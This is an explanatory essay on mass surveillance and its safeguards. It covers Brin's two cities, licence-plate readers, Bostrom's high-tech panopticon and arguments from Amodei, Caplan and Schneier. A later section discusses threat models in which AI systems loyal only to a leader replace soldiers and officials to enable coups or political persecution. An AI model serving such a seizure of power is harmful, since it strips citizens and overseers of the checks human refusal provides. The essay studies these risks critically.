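# One-way surveillance of populations by those in power, and the safeguards against it

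## What one-way surveillance is, and how two-way accountability differs

One-way surveillance is monitoring in which the people being watched cannot see what the watchers do or hold them to account. Examples include a government agency that secretly reads private messages and a company that builds files on customers who know almost nothing about the company. Cameras, phones and databases have extended the practice from single buildings to whole populations, and artificial intelligence (AI) now lets computers do much of the watching.

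The physicist and science fiction writer David Brin (1998), in *The Transparent Society*, illustrated the choice between one-way surveillance and two-way accountability with two imaginary cities. In both, tiny cameras are on every lamp post and rooftop, and street crime has nearly vanished. In one city, the pictures go only to police headquarters, where officers scan them for offences and perhaps for unwelcome opinions. In the other, any resident can view any camera on a wristwatch. A woman walking home checks that nobody is lurking around the corner, and a parent looks for a child who has wandered off. An officer arresting a shoplifter follows the rules carefully because she knows that strangers are watching. Residents have banned cameras from some indoor places, but not from the police station, where anyone can watch bookings and the camera control room.

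In the book's first chapter, *The Challenge of an Open Society*, Brin imagines that residents of the closed city might believe official statements that the cameras were removed a year or two ago, when the authorities have only made them smaller.

### Three questions

The two cities have the same equipment but differ in who can see whom, who knows about the watching, and who can act on what it reveals. Real systems can be compared in the same way. In the closed city, the police watch residents without being watched themselves, residents may not know about the cameras, and only officials can use the pictures. In the open city, residents and police can watch each other, everyone knows about it, and a resident who sees an officer misbehave can file a complaint backed by evidence.

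Knowing that they are being watched does not by itself protect people. The classic example is the panopticon, a circular prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham described in *Panopticon*, a series of letters written in 1787. Cells line the rim, and blinds and partitions hide an inspector in a lodge at the centre. Prisoners can never tell whether anyone is watching, so they have to behave as though someone always is. The plan works only if they know about the inspector. Bentham did want a check on the inspector, and proposed letting any curious member of the public visit, but the prisoners still would not be able to see him.

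Two-way accountability means that people under watch can observe, question and punish those who watch them. Brin proposes a demanding version he calls reciprocal transparency, in which citizens see the powerful as fully as the powerful see them. In weaker versions, citizens see only some of what the watchers do, or appoint someone to look on their behalf.

### The terms

In Brin's closed city, only big business, the state and "certain well-heeled criminals" can use the cameras, and he calls these groups an elite. The word covers any small group with unusual power over others, in government, business or elsewhere. Its members need not be rich, and may include a county sheriff with a good database.

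Thomsen (2019), in *The concepts of surveillance and sousveillance*, defines surveillance as observing a person to a sufficient extent, in order to obtain information about that person, and by a method capable of obtaining it. A glance at a stranger's scarf on a train is too brief to count, and an interview does not count because the person knowingly hands over the information. The observer can be an institution or a piece of software. Thomsen leaves open whether any given case is right or wrong.

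The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) distinguishes targeted from untargeted surveillance in *Surveillance by intelligence services*. Targeted surveillance presupposes suspicion of a particular person or organisation, while untargeted surveillance starts without any. Untargeted surveillance of whole populations is usually called mass surveillance. FRA concedes that the line can blur, because an agency may collect everyone's data first and pick its target only after filtering them. Defenders and critics can describe such a system differently and both be accurate, since the collection is untargeted but the final selection is targeted.

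The engineer Steve Mann coined the word sousveillance, from the French for "under" and "to watch", to describe watching from below. *Sousveillance* (Mann, Nolan and Wellman, 2003) gives everyday examples, such as taxi passengers who photograph their drivers and citizens who photograph police officers at the door. Its best-known case is George Holliday's videotape of Los Angeles police beating Rodney King, a motorist they had stopped. The tape led to a trial of the officers, but the first jury did not convict them, and most of the many people who could see what had happened could do nothing about it.

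Thomsen doubts that "sousveillance" means anything distinct from surveillance. A lone Swedish agent who shadows Soviet spies in Moscow is weaker than the people he follows, as is a poor photographer staking out a film star's holiday, but most people would call both ordinary surveillance. This objection has force against anyone who treats surveillance and sousveillance as opposites. It has much less if sousveillance is defined as surveillance of the stronger party by the weaker, though "weaker" is vague.

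### Licence-plate cameras

A licence-plate reader is a camera with software that turns a picture of a number plate into text and stores it with the time and place. Police use readers to find stolen cars and missing people. One camera reveals little about any driver, but a searchable network of thousands holds a fairly good record of where many drivers have been.

The Associated Press reporters Tau and Burke (2025) investigated such a network in the United States for *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*. The Border Patrol monitors millions of drivers through its own cameras and has used those of other agencies, private companies and local police. Drivers see nothing in return, and when the reporters requested records, the agency's parent body instructed cities and counties in Arizona and Texas to withhold them.

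The Border Patrol often hides its license plate readers inside roadwork drums and barrels. Former officials said it had proposed dropping criminal charges to avoid disclosing where the cameras were. When its analysts find a route suspicious, they may ask local police to stop the car, and the officer then gives speeding or a tinted window as the reason. Among themselves, police call this a "wall" stop because it walls off the real reason.

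That secrecy also determines who can challenge the surveillance. In 2022 Texas deputies, tipped off by the Border Patrol, held Alek Schott of Houston at the roadside for more than an hour and searched his car but found nothing. He had been on an overnight business trip. Schott sued, and his lawyers recovered part of a group chat in which deputies and federal agents traded tips about drivers. His case was still pending in November 2025. The lawsuit let him learn something about the people watching him, but a driver who believes the story about the tinted window has no reason to sue. The Border Patrol's parent agency says that a "stringent, multi-layered policy framework" governs the cameras and that national security prevents it from giving details. That may be true, but drivers have no way to check.

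Washington State came close to the opposite arrangement. On 6 November 2025 a county court ruled that pictures from Flock Safety cameras were public records because they "are created and used to further a governmental purpose", as the digital rights group EFF quotes the ruling. Police in Redmond, Lynnwood and Skamania County then switched their cameras off, GeekWire's *Washington state cities turn off license plate reader cameras* reported; two other towns had done so before the ruling. The drawback was that a man could ask Spokane County for every sighting of his former partner's car in the past month, according to InvestigateWest's *Washington scrambles to regulate license plate cameras that could aid stalkers* (2026). Because the pictures showed ordinary drivers, publishing them would have let neighbours watch one another while revealing little about what the police did with the network.

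The Washington State Legislature's *Automated License Plate Reader Systems* (2026), in force since 30 March 2026, is a compromise. The public can no longer obtain the pictures, and agencies must delete most of them within 21 days. But agencies must also log who searched the system, when, for what purpose and under which case number, and keep that log for two years. They must register each system with the state's attorney general and publish the camera locations in annual reports. Wilful misuse is a crime, and anyone injured by a violation may sue.

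So the people of Washington can see the searches without seeing one another's journeys, a form of two-way accountability that neither of Brin's cities offers. It has weak points. *Closing the Blinds* (2026), an analysis by MRSC, a nonprofit that advises the state's local governments, explains that the ban on releasing pictures does not extend to the logs. But agencies must partly redact whatever identifies a vehicle, so a driver who reads a log may be unable to tell that an officer looked her up. The officer also supplies the stated purpose of the search, and the agency audits itself. The first annual reports are not due until December 2027, so it is too early to know how much the public will learn from them.

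### Recording and inferring

A plate reader records that a car passed a certain point at a certain minute, but someone has to infer that its driver is smuggling drugs. Zoe Hitzig, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, distinguishes between tracking what people do and inferring their intentions from what they say, think and feel. In *The age of spying*, Yank-Jacobs (2026) takes up her distinction and argues that governments and companies have until now collected far more information than they could interpret.

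The Border Patrol does both. Its software looks for abnormal "patterns of life", such as a quick trip to the border and back, and flags them for a person to inspect. Tau and Burke could not establish how the software defines an odd route. It is also unclear how often the software is right. One former agent said he found contraband 85 per cent of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for, while a former official in another sector knew of no successful seizure based on plate patterns alone. The deputy who searched Schott's car and found nothing remarked that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". These figures come from recollections and a passing remark, not from measurements.

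AI widens the range of such guesses. Yank-Jacobs cites a 2018 system that could predict a person's age, sex and smoking habits from a photograph of the retina, using patterns no human expert had noticed, and a recent working paper that used AI to infer the personality traits of almost 100,000 business graduates from their portraits. A doctor can check whether a patient smokes, but a guess about someone's character is far harder to check. It is harder still for that person to rebut a guess about what they were going to do, particularly if they never learn that anyone made it. An agency can also run new inferences on old records, so people who accepted the recording years ago did not necessarily accept what a computer can now infer from it.

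### Means and motive

New technology gives elites the means to watch everyone. It also gives them a reason to, because it puts dangerous tools in the hands of individuals, and officials fear what a few of them may do. In 2017, FRA observed that advances in technology had brought European intelligence services both new threats and new ways to fight them. The foreword to FRA's *Surveillance by intelligence services* (2015) similarly described how terrorist attacks had prompted governments to let the services widen their surveillance, just as digital tools made it possible to monitor communications on a large scale.

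Brin finds the pattern in most disputes over information. One party believes that another group is dangerous and that secrecy makes it more so, and so demands to see what that group is doing. His example from the 1990s is the FBI's campaign over encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. The bureau feared that criminals and terrorists would use encryption to evade court-ordered wiretaps, and it backed a series of "Clipper" proposals to keep its access. Opponents pointed out that the information would flow only one way, to government officials. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has since taken this fear much further, to the case for monitoring everyone in a world where one person could cause mass destruction.

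An elite that sincerely fears a catastrophe and one that wants to monitor its opponents will buy much the same surveillance equipment and give much the same explanation, so outsiders cannot easily infer the motive from either. If the evidence of danger is also secret, the public cannot tell which kind of elite it has.

### Four views

People who take seriously both the threats surveillance could prevent and the power it gives the watchers have reached four different conclusions. The first is that societies may have to watch everyone, because some future technology could let a handful of people kill millions. The second is that societies should ban mass surveillance or strictly limit it, because no government or company can safely hold such power. The third, held by Brin and Mann, is that citizens should watch the watchers. The fourth is that societies should keep some surveillance but build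 the systems so that outsiders can verify that the operators followed the rules, without seeing the secret data.

These views differ partly over values, but much of the disagreement is about facts. How far has AI cut the cost of watching everyone, which once required large numbers of clerks and listeners? Does watching everyone make people safer? Does it help rulers stay in power and frighten their critics into silence? Can citizens hold the powerful to account by filming them and publishing the footage? Do laws restrain the agencies that hold the data? Can the companies that make AI refuse to supply it for surveillance, or will a government buy it from someone else?

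## The case that dangerous technology requires watching everyone

Nick Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy.

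Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real bomb needed several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom supposes instead that a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because warning other physicists would have spread it and scientists abroad would have found it anyway. A ban on nuclear physics would have led students to guess at the reason. Some people would have blown up cities out of hatred, for ransom or to see what happened, and governments would eventually have raided homes and paid informants to find hidden glass.

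### The semi-anarchic default condition

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade.

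The condition has three parts. First, states cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Second, states have no reliable way to solve global problems together when their own security is at stake. Third, people's motives vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

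Bostrom describes four ways in which a technology could expose such a world to disaster:

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | Would watching individuals help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Yes, this is the central case |
| 2a | Powerful states gain a strong incentive to cause mass destruction | A nuclear war that favours whoever strikes first | Unclear, and it could make matters worse |
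| 2b | Many people gain from slightly harmful acts that add up to disaster | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Usually unnecessary, because the authorities can punish polluters afterwards |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Hardly, since nobody intends harm |

The case for watching everyone therefore rests mainly on the possibility that mass destruction becomes easy. The more damage one attack can do, the less easy it has to be. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb. But if the same five could make a germ that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

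The reasoning depends on large numbers. If N people have the means to attack, and each has a small independent chance p of doing so, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million, that chance is 63 per cent with a million capable people and more than 99 per cent with five million. Threats of punishment do not deter people who are ready to die, so the police would have to be watching already to stop them while they were still preparing.

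### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom sketches what such policing might look like and calls it the "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" (the Orwellian name is deliberate) around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. People may take it off only in places with adequate sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles.

The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. When something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People who keep refusing to stop may be arrested. Encrypting a message would not hide it, because the cameras would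 record it on the screen.

Bostrom calculates that the whole world could be under continuous surveillance for less than 1 per cent of world economic output if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. That is roughly $1.1 trillion a year for the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019. The $140 is a threshold, not an estimate of the cost when he wrote, and he does not break it down into equipment, computing and officers' wages. He thinks the system would plausibly pay for itself at that price, because less crime would reduce spending on police, courts and prisons.

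Bostrom builds some safeguards into the sketch. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation, and AI and human supervisors monitor the officers. In one variant, the system sends anonymised video to 100 random citizens, and the authorities see the original only if at least ten of them vote to investigate. He also suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system can operate, and using cryptography to show each official only what that official needs. He leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this in practice.

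### What Bostrom concludes

Bostrom does not recommend building the panopticon. He regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The possibility that it is true gives a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. The strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments on whether surveillance would be desirable.

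He also lists the dangers. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. People who believed that everything they did was on record might become guarded and conventional. A world government, which he thinks would also be needed to counter some technological threats, might fall to a harmful ideology or interest group and never again permit an alternative.

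Many readers have nonetheless taken the paper as a proposal. One participant in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, an online discussion of the draft, suggested reconsidering the panopticon passage before publication. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok attacked "Bostrom's plan" in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, and commenters objected that Bostrom had only analysed the idea. Tabarrok conceded some loose wording, but pointed to the summary at the top of Bostrom's paper, where Bostrom writes that a general capacity to deal with easy mass destruction would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". Bostrom therefore takes a position on what general protection would require, but not on whether that protection would justify the surveillance.

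To get from individual misuse to a duty to watch everyone, someone would have to defend five premises:

1. Someone will eventually invent a technology that lets one person or a small group cause mass destruction.
2. Enough people would use it to devastate civilisation.
3. Universal surveillance would catch them in time.
4. Nothing milder would do.
5. The watchers would be a lesser danger than the people they stop.

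Bostrom leaves the first open and argues for the second. He thinks the third is plausible for much of the range of such technologies, and that the fourth is true of any general solution. He leaves the fifth to others.

### The invention and its users

Nobody can settle the first premise by looking at the past, since a long run of white and grey balls is compatible with a black one further down. But people can look for technologies that might be black balls. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, says the candidate that worries him most is AI that could coach someone of average ability, over weeks or months, through making and releasing a biological weapon.

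By mid-2025, he writes, Anthropic's measurements suggested that AI models might already be giving substantial help in several relevant areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". He does not give the starting likelihood, so even the tripled figure could still be small. But he also thought that models without safeguards were approaching the point where they could guide someone with a science degree in a field other than biology through the entire process. That makes the first premise more plausible than it was in 2019, but it does not show that such a weapon would kill 15 per cent of humanity.

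On the second premise, Bostrom considers it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, but he gives no measurement. Some such people certainly exist. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and had also tried to produce anthrax and Ebola.

Amodei argues that the world has been protected because the people able to make a plague seldom want to. They tend to be highly educated, with stable careers and a lot to lose. The disturbed loner who wants to kill lacks the skill, but AI could supply it. Amodei thinks the best objection is that such people still might not use it, because a months-long project takes patience, a germ may infect its maker, and violent people often copy kinds of attack that are already notorious. He calls this "very flimsy protection", because the motive has to arise only once. He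 would bet against an immediate attack once one became widely possible, but he sees a serious risk over several years.

The exact number of people willing to use a weapon of mass destruction matters more for some weapons than for others. If only one person in a billion were willing, there would still be eight in the world. Civilisation could survive the horror of eight city-destroying bombs, but eight releases of a germ that could kill billions might well end it.

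### Catching them in time

Bostrom says that whether surveillance would work depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether they look different from innocent behaviour. The preparations in his own example would be hard to tell from innocent behaviour, because someone holding glass, metal and a battery may be mending a lamp.

The system would also have to be almost perfect. Suppose that everyone in a world of eight billion could destroy a city and one in a million wanted to. That makes 8,000 people, and if the police stopped 99 per cent of them, 80 cities would still be destroyed. To keep the expected loss below one city, the police would have to miss fewer than one attacker in 8,000. Software sensitive enough for that would raise false alarms, and even one per person per year would give officers about 22 million cases a day. An ordinary counter-terrorism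 programme may be worth having even if it misses some plots, so the record of such programmes is a poor guide here.

The surveillance would also have to cover the whole world. Bostrom writes that if a single release could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to stay out, including one whose constitution gives its citizens a right to privacy. The third premise therefore requires more international agreement or coercion than anyone has achieved, even for nuclear weapons.

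### Milder measures

Bostrom considers several alternatives and finds that each protects against only some inventions. Secrecy fails when other scientists can rediscover the idea. Controlling materials works for uranium but would not work for a common material such as glass. Changing people's motives helps less than one might expect, and he reckons that halving the number of people willing to cause mass devastation (the "apocalyptic residual") would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. A new weapon might let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so the number of attackers needed for devastation could lie anywhere across several powers of ten. Halving the number of willing attackers would prevent devastation only if the number needed fell between the old total and the new one, a range of about three-tenths of one power of ten.

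But he also recommends starting with partial measures. Laboratories could check the backgrounds of staff who handle dangerous germs. Governments could let only a few closely monitored suppliers make DNA, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that does it. A more limited panopticon might put tags only on "individuals of heightened concern".

Some of these measures would be easy to adopt. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. When he wrote in January 2026, US federal law did not require suppliers to screen orders for pathogens. He favours making screening compulsory, along with faster vaccine development and better air purification. Anthropic also runs software that blocks answers related to biological weapons, which accounts for close to 5 per cent of the total cost of running some of its models.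 Nothing obliged AI companies to keep such filters, and he worries that competition will tempt them to drop the filters to save money.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes that researchers map which technologies lead to which others and mark the dangerous branches before they are developed, so that governments can avoid them. He compares this to the knowledge of a car mechanic, who doesn't need a description of every part to know how the parts work together and which ones tend to fail. But researchers would lack the mechanic's experience of past failures, since nobody has seen a civilisation destroyed by its own invention. Ćirković answers that experts have often wrongly declared things impossible, though he admits that this does not show that mapping is feasible. A good map might also help attackers, a problem Bostrom raises about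 risk assessment in general.

Tabarrok puts his hope in antidotes such as cheap vaccines, protective equipment or stronger immune systems. He argues that faster progress would shorten the wait between a dangerous invention and its remedy. One commenter replied that a remedy must be deployed as well as discovered, and that a vaccine has to reach billions of people while a single person can release a germ. Another pointed out that ordinary defences fail by definition in Bostrom's scenario of easy mass destruction.

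That last reply saves the fourth premise but makes it partly circular. Milder measures fail against the weapon in the example because it is defined as cheap, invisible and impossible to defend against. Governments have not yet tried some of the obvious milder measures against engineered germs, and a state that does not make DNA suppliers check their orders can hardly say that only universal surveillance is left.

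Bostrom's better argument is that a panopticon would take many years to build, while the warning of a threat could be as short as hours or days. A scientist might publish a result one week and a blogger might explain the next how anyone could use it to kill millions. Bostrom therefore considers building the capacity in advance and leaving it mostly unused. This would mean living with what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that a future ruler would only need to switch on.

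### Limits on AI itself

If AI puts weapons within everyone's reach, governments could try to limit AI instead of watching its users. Someone would then have to check that everyone was obeying the limit, and critics fear this checking would itself lead to tyranny.

Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) describes how Thiel, co-founder of the surveillance company Palantir, put this fear in religious terms. He counted Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, among the "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who "argue for world government to stop science". This misreads Bostrom's paper, which calls a general halt to research unrealistic and potentially an existential catastrophe itself, and presents surveillance and global governance as ways to make further research safe. The columnist Ross Douthat has suggested to Thiel that Palantir's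 technology could be a tool for the Antichrist.

The worry about enforcement does not depend on reading Bostrom correctly, however. Amodei thinks stopping AI is untenable, partly because there is no meaningful way to enforce a halt and authoritarian states would carry on. He would slow those states by refusing to sell them advanced chips and chipmaking machines, which he calls the greatest single bottleneck.

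Controls like these fall on manufacturers, exporters and data centres, and do not require watching what people do at home. They would stay this narrow only while dangerous AI needed large amounts of specialised hardware. If someone could build it on an ordinary computer, inspectors would have to check ordinary computers too, and the problem would again resemble Bostrom's example of glass and batteries.

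### The danger from the watchers

The fifth premise does not follow from the vulnerable world hypothesis, even if the hypothesis is true. Bostrom sets his threshold for devastation well below extinction, and a civilisation might recover from losing 15 per cent of its people but might never recover from a world tyranny that could see every plot against it. But an easy weapon would remain available after the first disaster, so many more could follow.

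Tabarrok argues that a global surveillance state would be a catastrophic risk in its own right. To keep preventing disasters it would have to stay in power, which would give it reason to crush dissent and suppress any invention that might create rivals. It would want nuclear weapons and powerful AI for itself. Officials who could prevent a disaster might not do so, since governments often subsidise things that harm their own people. Someone who wanted to cause mass death might also apply to be a freedom officer.

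One commenter replied that unusually strong surveillance could be confined to particular activities and end once the danger passed. Tabarrok answered that this works only if there is a reliable way to take the powers back, and that Bostrom offers no design for a state that would use them well and then step down. Bostrom's partial answer is that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a cruder one that frightened governments would otherwise rush to build after an attack. This assumes the careful system would stay careful during the same crisis.

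Surveillance might also create some of the enemies it is meant to catch. Ćirković suggests that totalitarian rule drives some of its victims to hate humanity. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade after Red Guards beat her father to death. A fictional character is weak evidence, and Bostrom himself estimates that doubling the number of willing attackers would add only modestly to the risk. Even so, the effect would make an already demanding standard of policing harder to meet.

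Amodei accepts much of the first two premises but opposes watching everyone. He thinks people should worry about powerful actors using AI to seize or hold power, "likely substantially more so" than about individuals using it to destroy. Autocrats have so far needed many people to carry out their orders, some of whom refuse. AI could remove that limit. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) cautions that surveillance infrastructure is also spreading in states without a history of authoritarianism. Amodei would treat domestic mass surveillance with AI as entirely illegitimate, even in democracies, and he warns that an overreaction to bioterrorism could lead to "an autocratic surveillance state".

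## The case that mass surveillance must be banned or narrowly limited

Bostrom leaves open whether the watchers would be less dangerous than the people they stop. Opponents of mass surveillance think the watchers would be more dangerous, because a small group able to watch everyone else might never lose power. They argue that rulers have always needed many people to help them watch and repress the rest, and that AI could do much of this work instead. They add that AI could find a government's opponents before they organise, and that a government facing no organised opposition may never end.

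These steps come from different writers, who do not all agree. The last step draws mainly on the economist Bryan Caplan's history of totalitarian regimes, but Caplan doubts that better surveillance would prolong a tyranny.

### The people a ruler needs

Caplan's chapter *The totalitarian threat*, in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), explains why the most ambitious dictatorships needed a ruling party, police, prisons, an army and control of the press and the economy. They wanted to remake human nature, but people do not want to change their behaviour, so threats worked only if the state carried them out on a massive scale.

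Any of these helpers might refuse an order. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers and executives on his podcast, gives the example of the Berlin Wall in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026). The wall fell in 1989 when East German border guards would not shoot people trying to cross, and Patel credits the guards with bringing down the whole regime.

A shortage of staff also limits how many people a government can single out. In *Digital Threat Modeling Under Authoritarianism* (2025), the security technologist Bruce Schneier describes how the Trump administration pursued perceived enemies for mortgage fraud. He argues that people have to give the government so much information that officials can find something to prosecute in almost anyone's file. But he says "this sort of targeted attack doesn't scale", and most people will never be high on the list of targets.

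### AI in their place

AI might let governments investigate political enemies on a large scale. Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) imagines that the US tax agency replaces its staff with AI, and describes this as arguably possible for much of the work with the models of the time. The agency's leaders could then open investigations into large numbers of political enemies. A human inspector who reads the news might notice that the targets were political enemies, but an AI system that receives one file at a time might have no way of knowing, even if its makers had trained it to refuse political orders.

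Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made a similar argument about seizures of power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought. A leader who replaced soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him would no longer need human support for a coup. Amodei applies the point to democracies. They have safeguards against turning the army and intelligence agencies on their own people, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might use them to get around those safeguards.

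This step is more convincing for desk work than for the use of force. Software can already read messages and flag tax returns, but people still have to make the arrests and guard the prisons. Patel expects AI to make up 99 per cent of the workforce within 20 years, including soldiers and police, and Amodei worries about swarms of armed drones. Until such machines exist in large numbers, a ruler with perfect information would still depend on people who could refuse to act on it.

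Patel thinks the information will soon be obtainable. No agency has the staff to watch every camera feed, check every transaction and read every message, but AI removes that limit, and by his estimate the cost of analysing the footage is falling fast. He argues that some forms of mass surveillance are already legal in the United States and have only been impractical. Once they become practical, the only remaining barrier is "the political expectation that this is not something we do here".

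### Finding opponents early

Amodei's essay describes what a government might do without that barrier. Sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any computer system and then read and make sense of all the world's electronic communications. It could list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. By looking across billions of conversations, it could "detect pockets of disloyalty forming, and stamp them out before they grow".

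Amodei is describing AI more capable than any that existed when he wrote in January 2026. But a government might not need to break into anything. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he warns that AI could infer the innermost details of people's lives from widely available information.

Timing matters because a revolt depends on people finding out that others share their views and agreeing to act together. If the police remove the first few organisers, the people who agree with them may never learn how many others do.

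Surveillance of this kind could also be much less accurate than Bostrom's panopticon would have to be. A dictatorship could survive missing many critics, so long as they never became numerous enough to organise. A ruler willing to imprison innocent people can also tolerate false alarms. These may frighten everyone else into caution, although they also create grievances.

### Whether such a regime would end

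The main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last long, but Caplan thinks this was mostly luck rather than inevitable. Nazi Germany fell only because foreign armies defeated it. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their governments were very secure even while millions starved.

The trouble came with their successors. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers and admitted that Stalin had been a tyrant. Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy. Mikhail Gorbachev began moderate reforms that he could not control, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Caplan argues that senior officials lost faith in their own system because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could prevent this by cutting itself off from the world, but it would then fall behind its rivals.

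Caplan therefore concludes that better surveillance "is unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer". Such regimes could already keep a nation in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The real threat to them was the secret sceptic inside the party, whom cameras would do little to expose. He worries more about brain scans that could detect disloyal thoughts, drugs that make people docile, genetic screening, and medicine that keeps a dictator alive indefinitely.

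This is a serious problem for the fourth step. It may be less serious than it was in 2008, because the AI that Amodei describes would serve some of the same purposes as Caplan's brain scans. If software could infer loyalty from years of private messages, a ruling party could use it to screen candidates for the leadership, and surveillance would help solve the problem of succession. Nobody has shown that software can do this, and a party would struggle to test it on ambitious officials who have spent their careers hiding their doubts, because the party would not know what they really believed.

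Caplan's worst case is a single totalitarian world government, under which nobody could see a better way of life elsewhere. He puts the probability that one will emerge within the next 1,000 years, and then last for 1,000 years or more, at 5 per cent. If the number of independent countries does not fall in that time, his estimate drops to 0.1 per cent. If it falls to one, the estimate rises to 25 per cent. He admits that these numbers involve guesswork, but his fear depends strongly on political unification. This is relevant to Bostrom's panopticon because it would have to cover every country.

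Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one. Caplan replied that any world government would probably start out democratic, and that the danger was that it might become totalitarian.

Amodei thinks tyranny could last even in a divided world. Several powers might each use AI to repress their own people, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and the people would have no comparable AI to resist with. A tyranny also would not have to be totalitarian to last. Caplan observes that ordinary authoritarian governments have been quite durable. Many offer reasonable prosperity, so their officials are less likely to lose heart when they travel abroad.

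### Twenty-five years of bulk collection

People can oppose mass surveillance without expecting it to produce a permanent dictatorship. Schneier and Cohn (2026), in *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough*, base their case on what the United States has done since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Americans feared that anyone could be the enemy, and the government responded by trying to watch everyone, everywhere. It moved from wiretapping particular suspects to tapping the internet's main cables and collecting telephone records in bulk.

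The telephone programme began on the president's claimed authority alone. In 2006 the government secretly based it on a new interpretation of Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which had previously authorised only more targeted access to records. Officials confirmed the programme only in 2013, after Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, leaked documents about it. In 2015 an appeals court rejected the interpretation, and Congress ended the indiscriminate collection.

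Schneier and Cohn argue that mass surveillance has since spread far beyond counterterrorism. Immigration agents use it in their operations and against protesters, and private venues such as Madison Square Garden in New York use facial recognition. Governments now get most of their mass surveillance data from private companies, so whatever a company collects to sell advertising may end up with the police. The FBI's director has confirmed to Congress that the bureau buys information about Americans from data brokers, which gather and sell personal data, and that it intends to continue.

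In 25 years, they write, the security agencies have never published a full analysis of the programmes' costs and benefits, or shown that the programmes stopped attacks that other methods would have missed. That does not prove the programmes useless, but it is reasonable to expect the agencies to have made their case by now. *Expert Views on Privacy and Civil Liberties 25 Years After September 11* (Laperruque, 2026) surveyed nine specialists, who generally agreed that rights had declined but disagreed about how far.

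The telephone programme is also evidence against the most pessimistic version of the argument, because a court and a legislature did stop it, though only after about 14 years and a leak.

### What opponents would prohibit

The most modest proposal is to require a warrant before officials search data they already hold. It mainly concerns Section 702, the law under which US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies. Messages from Americans who write to those foreigners end up in the same database, which the FBI can search for an American's name. The FBI made 3.4 million such searches without a warrant in 2021, according to Tech Policy Press' *Congress Has One Chance to Require a Warrant*. EPIC (2023), a privacy group, wants every agency to show a judge probable cause before such a search.

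A second proposal would stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. FAI's *Time to Make a Deal Ending the Surveillance Stalemate* reports that members of both parties have called for this. The Trump administration, however, has pressed Congress to renew Section 702 unchanged. Reason's *Congress Should Be in No Rush To Renew FISA's Section 702* (2026) reports that Representative Andy Biggs, a Republican, introduced a bill in 2026 that combined a warrant rule with a ban on such purchases, but later backed down under pressure. Amodei also wants Congress to close this loophole, because AI makes purchased data far more revealing.

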